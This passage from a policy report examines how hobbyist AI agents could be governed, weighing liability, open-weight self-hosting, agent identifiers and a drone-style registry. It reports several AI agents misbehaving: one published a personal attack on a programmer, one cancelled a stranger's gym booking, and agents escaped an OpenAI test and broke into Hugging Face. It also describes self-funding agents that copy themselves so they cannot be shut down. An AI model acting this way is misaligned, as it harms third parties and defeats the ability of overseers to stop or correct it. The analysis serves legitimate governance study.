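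No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The government could therefore use the same legal theory for another order. Few hobbyists could afford to challenge one, and an order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can rule.

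### What customer checks cost banks

Banks have carried out customer checks for decades, so they offer the best evidence of what a general duty might cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The American figure is nearly $160 a year for every adult in the country, while a hobbyist whose agent costs four cents a day pays the model provider less than $15 a year.

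The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which surveys banks about their costs and also sells them compliance products, so it has some incentive to produce a high figure. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 banks and found that complying with the main anti-money-laundering law took between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses in 2018. The burden was generally heavier for small banks. The two figures are not directly comparable because the LexisNexis survey covers a wider range of institutions and compliance work.

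AI providers would need to spend far less than $160 per customer. Most of a bank's costs come from ongoing work such as investigating suspicious transactions, while a single automated passport check might cost a dollar or two. But if the law also required providers to investigate and report suspicious agents, one hour of a reviewer's time would cost more than a cheap account brings in all year. Banks facing the same problem have closed the accounts of whole categories of customers, such as small money-transfer firms, instead of judging each one, and AI providers could easily do the same to hobbyists.

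### How much crime the checks stop

The best-known estimates suggest that banks' anti-money-laundering work achieves little. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol calculated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

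Both estimates divide a fairly well-known number, the money seized, by a very uncertain one, the total amount of criminal money. Defenders of the system also object to measuring it by seizures, because that leaves out the crimes people gave up when they couldn't open an account, which are hard to count. Bank records also help with investigations that don't end in a seizure. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, an estimated 72% said they had used reports that banks file under the anti-money-laundering law in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

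This objection is good, but it doesn't show that the benefits exceed the costs. A survey in which investigators say they used a report doesn't measure how many cases would have failed without it. The fairest conclusion is that customer checks help trace people after a crime, but their effect on the amount of crime is unknown.

For hobby agents, tracing is the more useful benefit. Most operators aren't hiding criminal profits, so a careless one is unlikely to use a false identity. The banks' poor record against professional launderers is therefore weak evidence of whether a provider could find someone like Rathbun's operator. It is more relevant to paid spammers and thieves, who would have the same reasons as launderers to evade the checks.

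Banking also shows that a rule may achieve very little without enforcement. Egan and Heim describe how American regulators failed to enforce reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also led more customers to evade them. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums between days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

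An operator could split an agent's work between model providers in the same way. Rathbun's operator did something similar, though perhaps only to try out different models. Outlawing the practice would be a mistake, because it is sensible to use a cheap model for easy steps and a better one for hard steps. Providers could instead share information about suspicious customers, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict this.

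### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have recently focused on the companies that develop the most powerful models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

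| Proposal | What developers would face | What a hobbyist might notice |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Probably nothing, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Later access to new models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Federal safety standards, government evaluators inside the company, liability for some harm | Tighter limits on what an unattended agent can do |

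The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set duties that varied with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of its sponsors as saying that it concerned only a "handful of companies". A person who connects a finished model to OpenClaw isn't developing a frontier model in any ordinary sense, and would have no new duty to register, keep logs or supervise the agent.

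The MONITOR Act would have the clearest effect on which models hobbyists can use. If approval took three months, hobbyists would get each new model three months later, and so would people who want to misuse it. But approval applies to the model, not to what an operator does with it. An evaluator might establish that a model won't help build a weapon without knowing that somebody will tell it "don't stand down" and give it a blog. The models behind the incidents at matplotlib and the gym could probably have passed any test aimed at catastrophic risks.

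The SAFE AI draft goes further. It would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, hobbyists would see little change until the summer of 2028.

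### Making developers pay for unintended harm

The part of the SAFE AI draft that matters most for hobby agents would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Trahan has proposed something similar in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under existing law, a victim normally has to show that the developer was careless.

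Andrew's agent, for example, cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waitlist. If the same thing happened in the United States under such a law, the stranger could make a claim against Anthropic, which is easy to find and can pay, but the claim would be worth very little.

Shambaugh's case would be harder because nobody has established which company's model wrote the attack on him. It is also unclear whose intention counts. If Rathbun's operator secretly ordered the article, the developer could argue that the action was intended and that the operator should pay. The developer would then have a strong reason to search its logs for the order and produce them. This could be a useful side effect, since developers currently have little reason to look.

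The argument for this liability is that developers can reduce the risk for everybody at once. A change in training could make millions of agents ask before cancelling something that belongs to another person, while operators would have to be persuaded one by one to follow a rule. The argument against is that the developer doesn't control some parts of the agent, such as its approval settings and personality file. If the developer pays for every accident, operators also have less reason to be careful, unless the developer can recover the money from those who ignored warnings.

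Developers would probably respond by changing what they sell to hobbyists. If one agent in a thousand does $2,000 of damage a year, as assumed earlier, the expected cost is $2 per agent a year. That is trivial for an agent that costs $590 a month to run, but about 14% of the yearly revenue from one that costs four cents a day. A developer could add a small charge, require an approval step before accepting traffic from outside frameworks, or allow unattended agents only in its own products, where it can monitor them. The last option would be safest for the company, but it would end much of the current hobby, at least on that company's models.

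An approval step would be a much better result. The law could encourage it by reducing a developer's liability when the developer offered a working approval control and the operator deliberately switched it off. The person who chose to run the agent unattended would then bear most of the loss, and people who left the control on would see only an occasional question on their phones.

### China's approach to OpenClaw

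China already had broad identity rules when OpenClaw was released. Its Cybersecurity Law has required many online services to verify users' real identities since 2017, usually through a phone number registered to a named person. A Chinese hobbyist who buys access to a domestic model therefore generally has a name on file somewhere before running an agent.

The measures aimed at OpenClaw itself in early 2026 were mostly about security. On February 5 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured installations could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. It advised organisations to check whether their installations were reachable from the internet and to strengthen access controls. In March a vulnerability platform run by the ministry published a list of dos and don'ts, including using the latest official version and giving the agent no more access than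 it needs. Australia's cyber security agency gave individuals similar advice in August.

The firmer restrictions applied to institutions. Bloomberg reported in March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. At about the same time, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies for people who built businesses on it. Chinese officials evidently considered an agent inside a state bank more dangerous than one on a hobbyist's laptop. Restricting institutions makes sense if the main concern is leaked data, but it does little to protect strangers from harassment by a hobbyist's agent.

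Real-name rules should make it easier for the Chinese police to find the operator in such a case. They also make it easier to find someone whose agent posts criticism of the government, and a country that copied the rules would give its own officials the same ability. Registering a phone number doesn't keep an agent's control panel off the open internet, so the ministry still had to tell people how to configure the software.

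## Self-hosted agents and proposals to make every agent traceable

Usage policies, identity checks and China's real-name rules work mostly through companies that sell access to models. Operators can avoid all three by running an open-weight model themselves. Anyone may download such a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces.

### What changes without a provider

An agent with a local model runs the same loop as any other agent, but the framework sends its requests to a program on a machine the operator controls. No company receives the requests, so none can read or refuse them, and there is no account to suspend. Anyone the agent harms has no provider to complain to.

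Nobody can recall the model either, because an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would not affect copies already saved on people's disks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that once developers release a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it.

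Many open-weight models have some training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI found that refusals barely hindered its hacking tests, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A hobbyist who leaves the training alone keeps whatever protection it gives, but it would probably not have prevented a critical blog post or a gym booking, because neither looks much like a harmful request.

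How much oversight disappears depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who else can read what it processes | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through its developer's API | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model, through a hosting company's API | The hosting company | The hosting company, though others sell the same model |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Normally nobody | The machine's owner |
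| Open-weight model at home | Nobody | Nobody, unless the police come to the door |

Hobbyists can have legitimate reasons to run a model at home. AISI lists privacy as one benefit and stability as another, because no provider can change or discontinue a downloaded model. That stability matters to hobbyists whose projects broke each time Anthropic revised its subscription rules. Some protections also remain when the model is local. A framework can still hold messages for approval, and a website can still delete what the agent posts.

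### What runs at home and on rented machines

Memory is the main limit on which models a home computer can run. People commonly compress models to about four bits per parameter, so a model with 35 billion parameters needs 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a top gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks a model of this size, Qwen4 35B A3B, among the two best small open models in its *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. The best large one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the firm's *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. It would need 1.4 terabytes, or 44 such cards, so a hobbyist who wants to use it has to rent computing power.

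Models that run on home computers have improved quickly on the same hardware. *The LLM Time Machine* tested successive models on one laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. In September 2024, the best model that ran well on it had 72 billion parameters, scored 71 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and generated 8 tokens a second. By April 2026, the best had 27 billion parameters, scored 86, and generated 22 tokens a second, enough to write a 500-token reply in 23 seconds.

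A self-hosted agent costs little to run once someone owns the machine. If it wakes 48 times a day and keeps a 500-watt computer busy for a minute each time, it uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about seven cents at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Price is therefore no more of a limit on home agents than on agents that use the cheapest hosted models.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. The research group Epoch AI lists its findings in *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

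| Source | What it tested | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks on a network | Almost 7 months for the better open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
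| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers tune their models to the published questions. Models that fit on a home computer are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single gaming graphics card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, and warned that the gap in real use might be longer.

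Even a ten-month gap is little reassurance about the kind of harm hobby agents have done so far. Andrew's agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it cancelled a stranger's gym booking. By June anyone could download GLM-5.2, which AISI found comparable to Opus 4.6 on separate hacking tasks. Writing a personal attack on a programmer takes less skill than those tasks. Open models can also do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

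### Defenders use open models too

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran the model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the analysis didn't send any stolen passwords outside the company.

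The attackers in this case came from the laboratory of a developer of closed models, and an open model helped clean up after the attack. Hugging Face sells services around open models, so it has a commercial interest in an account that favors them, but it also writes that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides of the dispute. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

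Programmes such as Daybreak and Defense Access partly solve Hugging Face's problem by letting approved defenders use hosted models with fewer refusals. But a defender has to apply before the attack, and the logs would still go to an outside company. A small firm or a volunteer maintainer is even less likely to already have approval.

Both arguments can be right about different models. Defenders benefit from having a capable open model, but that doesn't require every new ability to become public immediately. AISI treats the months between closed and open release as time for defenders to prepare.

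### Agents that pay their own bills

A self-hosted agent normally depends on its operator for electricity and hardware. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if an agent could earn the money for its own computing. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent system that obtains its own resources and acts without ongoing human involvement, and they describe four levels of progress toward it.

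A level 1 agent is an ordinary agent that uses a person's accounts and money. A level 2 agent pays its own costs, but its host can still shut it down. A level 3 agent can start copies of itself elsewhere, so shutting down one machine doesn't stop it. A level 4 agent can also revise its methods when a website changes its rules or a source of income ends. It might have no user who can switch it off, whereas even the most independent agent on the autonomy scale in the Knight Institute essay has one.

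The condition for level 2 is that expected income at least covers costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the expected revenue over some period. The costs cover running the model, paid tools, computing and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported that his agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or 10 cents a post. An agent on Claude Opus 5.5 that wakes every half hour and loads its full history costs $19.68 a day before it does any work. That would leave about three cents to write each post, but a single request with a 5,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply costs four cents. On a cheap model, the same agent would make a profit for as long as the income lasted.

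Qu and colleagues accept that long-term self-funding is unproven. Existing tests mostly give agents one task at a time, websites ban automated accounts, and a stranger could trick an agent into giving its money away.

The nearest examples come from cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal had its own money, but the money was a gift, and the agent depended on an account that X could close. Spore.fun's agents go further by issuing their own tokens, paying for computing and producing offspring. They run inside sealed hardware that hides the program even from the machine's owner. Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that the people who launched these agents can neither reach the agents' keys nor switch them off. The agents still need people to buy their tokens and supply the machines. Qu and colleagues consider most such projects fragile because they rely on a single source of income.

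For level 3, copies must start faster than others can shut them down. Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common these agents are, but couldn't prevent them from existing. That is probably true, but such control could still be useful. Most laws only make something rarer, and slower copying or faster removal could make a group of agents shrink instead of grow.

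### Nobody to hold responsible, or nobody able to stop it

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a person responsible for the system, from an incapacitation gap, where even a known, cooperative person can't stop it.

The MJ Rathbun case involved only the accountability gap. Scott Shambaugh couldn't find out who was running MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked him, but its operator could have switched it off at any moment. An agent on a home computer is usually in the same position, since its owner can unplug the computer.

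Hu and Rong illustrate the other gap with Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Imprisoning him did not stop the program, because nobody has the power to change or remove it.

Each gap needs its own remedy. A register of operators would have helped Shambaugh, but if nobody can stop an agent, registering it only identifies who is to blame. Hu and Rong discuss a proposal for companies that people own and AI agents run. They point out that a victim could sue such a company, but the company would still have no way to shut the agent down.

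Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, and perhaps require it to carry insurance. They would also keep the people who launch or profit from an agent liable, because otherwise anyone could release a harmful agent and avoid liability by blaming it. Seizing funds could stop a self-funding agent if a court can reach the money.

### Ball's case for identifiers

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2026 that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. Ball reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of such agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can't be unsafe. Readers can't check these private conversations, but experiments like ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity, make Ball's account plausible.

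Ball thinks a full ban would mostly be a mistake, because an agent that can't earn money legally would have to earn it illegally, much as the war on drugs gave the drug trade to criminals. Ball also thinks that banning open-weight models wouldn't prevent self-sovereign agents, and that more open models might help people defend themselves.

The comparison with drugs works best for agents that are already running and is weaker as an objection to punishing the people who release them. A law could forbid people to launch agents they have deliberately made impossible to stop, and it would apply before the agents needed an income. Ball seems open to this, since he suspects that such releases may one day count as crimes. The law wouldn't catch everyone, but it might deter an artist who has a reputation and money to lose.

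Instead of a ban, Ball wants every agent to have a persistent identifier, somewhat like a Social Security number. When an agent acts for a person, everyone it deals with should be able to see that it has an owner. An agent with no owner would have its own identifier, so banks and websites could block it if it committed crimes and trade with it if it behaved well. Ball would also keep ownerless agents from doing things like buying property or using construction machinery.

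It is unclear what the number should identify. In *Re: Announcing the 10-Year SSI Revision Project*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, one participant asked whether an agent's identity belongs to the model, the running copy or whoever wrote the first prompt. Ball considers attaching the number to the model, so that crimes by one copy could count against all ownerless copies. Ball expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and thinks this rule would give them a reason to make their successors behave well. An identifier tied to the model would work badly for hobby agents. Rathbun, for example, switched between several companies' models and could edit its own personality file, so only its operator stayed the same.

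### Earlier designs and American standards

Researchers had proposed agent identifiers before OpenClaw existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) combines them with activity logs and real-time monitoring. For agents that no large company hosts, it suggests that computing providers and the services an agent uses could ask for the identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching information, such as a history of incidents, to each running copy of an AI system.

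*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes how a person could prove that an agent acts for them. The method builds on the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons. One digital token identifies the person, another describes the agent, and a third, issued by the person, states what the agent may do. A gym's website could check the third token and see that Andrew's agent had permission to manage Andrew's bookings and nobody else's.

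Hu and Rong describe a version from cryptocurrency developers called "Know Your Agent", which gives an agent an identity and a reputation that others can look up. But the identity may lead only to a cryptocurrency address, and a victim who doesn't know whose address it is can't send the owner a complaint or a lawsuit.

In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched an AI agent standards initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they can access. The paper concentrates on agents inside organisations, which already have staff directories and administrators. Common technical standards could later make identifiers practical for hobbyists, but nothing in this work requires hobbyists to use them.

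### How America registers hobby drones

Drones are a test case for registration in a cheap, powerful hobby. Like agents, they let a private person affect strangers from a distance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires recreational flyers to register if their drone weighs more than 250 grams. Registration costs $5, lasts three years and covers every drone the person flies for fun. All recreational flyers must also take a free online safety test, and can correct wrong answers until they pass.

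Since September 2023, drones that need registration have normally also had to broadcast an identification number, their position and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to a name, which it may share with the police.

In 2015 an FAA task force based the 250-gram limit on an estimate of harm. It assumed that a blow to the head with 80 joules of energy would be fatal 30% of the time. A 250-gram object falling at about 25 metres a second carries roughly that much energy (½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 joules). After accounting for how rarely a falling drone would hit anyone, the task force estimated less than one death per 20 million flight hours.

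Agents have no equivalent of weight. A small model can send as much spam as a large one, so the number of parameters would be a poor threshold. What the agent may do to strangers would be a better one:

| | Hobby drones | A possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Owners of drones over 250 grams | Operators whose agents publish or write to strangers |
| Training | Free online test | Short test on approvals, passwords and how to stop an agent |
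| Identification in use | Radio broadcast | Digital signature on the agent's requests and messages |
| Who can find the name | The FAA, and police through it | A registrar, after a credible complaint |

Nadia, the hypothetical hobbyist whose agent summarises newsletters and drafts replies for her to send, would be exempt. Rathbun's operator would have to register.

Nearly 300,000 drone owners registered in the first 30 days after the FAA's system opened in December 2015. Registration was easy and cheap, and the FAA refunded the fee for those who registered in that period. In 2017 a federal court struck down the registration requirement for hobbyists because an earlier law had barred the FAA from regulating model aircraft, but Congress restored it that December.

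Enforcement has been much weaker. In August 2024 the FAA announced $341,413 in proposed fines against 27 people for violations between October 2022 and June 2024. The agency says it receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month, which would be over 2,000 in that period. These figures suggest that a careless flyer is unlikely to be fined, though they don't give an exact rate, because some sightings are mistaken and some offenders receive only a warning. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that local police knew little about the broadcast system and that the FAA had given them limited help in using it.

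A few months later, New Jersey residents reported seeing mysterious drones. The FBI received about 5,000 tips and considered fewer than 100 worth pursuing. Officials concluded that people had been seeing lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. A broadcast number is of little use to a witness who doesn't have the app to read it or is looking at a plane. People online would make similar mistakes about agents, and might report a human with an odd writing style.

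### Surveillance and anonymous speech

If an agent showed the same identifier to a clinic, a job site and a dating service, the three could work out that they were dealing with one person and combine what they knew. Giving each website a different identifier would prevent this, and the agent would still be traceable after a complaint if the registrar could match the identifiers.

The registrar would then hold the sensitive list, and governments tend to find new uses for such lists. In June 2025, an executive order told the FAA to work toward giving police automated, real-time access to the names of the people behind drone broadcasts. A federal court had ruled in 2022 that drone pilots can't generally expect their location during a flight to stay private. The court's reasoning is reasonable for an object in public airspace, but much less so for an agent that reads its owner's email.

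Ball wants a system that "preserves the possibility of anonymity for human speech", including anonymous social media accounts. When an agent does the posting, it is difficult to decide whose speech it is. Suppose a factory worker writes a complaint about her employer and has her agent post it. She is still the author, and she could lose her job if her name were visible. American law has long protected anonymous pamphlets. But Rathbun's operator could also have called the article about Shambaugh anonymous speech.

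Keeping the name with a registrar would protect the worker from her employer and still give Shambaugh a way to reach the operator. That protection would depend on the registrar rejecting weak complaints, since an angry employer can file one too. Ball doubts that Americans would trust a federal scheme and thinks a start-up or non-profit might have to run the registry instead.

### Evasion, and doubts about registration itself

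People who intend harm won't register, or will do it under a stolen or borrowed identity. Smugglers, for example, don't register their drones. Hu and Rong add that an identifier needs somebody to issue it, and nobody has to issue one for an agent released anonymously. The burden would therefore fall mostly on honest hobbyists.

This objection is decisive if the aim is to catch criminals. It matters less for careless operators, who have caused much of the trouble with hobby agents. Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment and gave a qualified apology. Someone like that might well have filled in a form that was free, especially if OpenClaw had offered it during installation.

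In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) raise a broader doubt about identity, registration and licensing schemes. They see these as more automated systems for controlling automated systems, which leave people with less and less to decide. They want humans to lead audits, and they want each agent's goals recorded so that responsibility can be traced to a person.

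Part of their worry applies to a register. A website that automatically rejects agents with a poor score could exclude someone because of a false complaint that no person ever reviews. However, their remedy has limits for hobbyists. Rathbun's goals were recorded in its personality file, but hardly anyone reading them beforehand would have expected the attack. Human auditors also couldn't visit every home computer. Human judgement would be most useful after a complaint, when there is a specific action to examine and a transcript to request.

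### What websites, payment firms and hosts can refuse

The main reply to the evasion problem is that even an agent whose model runs at home needs other people's services. Rathbun needed a GitHub account and a website. A self-funding agent also needs somewhere to keep its money and, unless it has its own machine, somewhere to run. If those services refuse agents without identifiers, an operator who doesn't register can still run an agent but can't do much with it.

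Tornado Cash offers some evidence that intermediaries can make a program much less useful even when nobody can switch it off. Studies that Hu and Rong cite found that American sanctions left the program intact but sharply reduced the money passing through it, because other companies stopped dealing with it. An agent that loses most of its income this way may no longer be able to pay for its computing.

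Companies already have some of the tools for tracing agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that sites can confirm where they came from, and a self-hosted agent could do the same if a registrar vouched for its signature. Banks and card companies already have to verify their customers' identities. Cloud companies could ask who is responsible for an agent before renting it a machine, without the huge computing thresholds that earlier proposals set for customer checks. Cryptocurrency is the obvious gap because, as Qu and colleagues point out, some model and cloud services already accept it.

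Websites have more trouble recognizing an agent than people have recognizing a drone, because an agent that uses its operator's browser and account can look like the operator. If a site can't tell which visitors are agents, it can refuse unidentified agents only by asking every visitor to prove they are human. A rule meant for hobby agents then subjects the whole public to an identity check.

Adler and colleagues (2024) proposed a less intrusive check in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer confirms once that someone is a real person, and that person can then prove it to websites without revealing their identity. People could still let an agent use their credential, but if each person had only one per site, they couldn't easily open a hundred accounts there. This would limit fleets of agents like those behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations.

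Refusal also gives private companies power over people who have done nothing wrong. Hu and Rong argue that rules built into technical systems must be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and must not let anyone dominate others. A hobbyist would be worse off if GitHub, a bank and a cloud company all shut them out on the same day than if Anthropic suspended them, because switching providers wouldn't help. A registrar would therefore need an appeals process with human reviewers and a deadline.

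With such a system, Shambaugh could have clicked on a label beside Rathbun's pull request and sent a complaint to its anonymous operator. If the operator had not replied within a day, the registrar could have suspended the identifier and GitHub could have blocked the agent from posting, whichever models it was using. The article would still have appeared, but the agent might not have kept submitting code for another six days.
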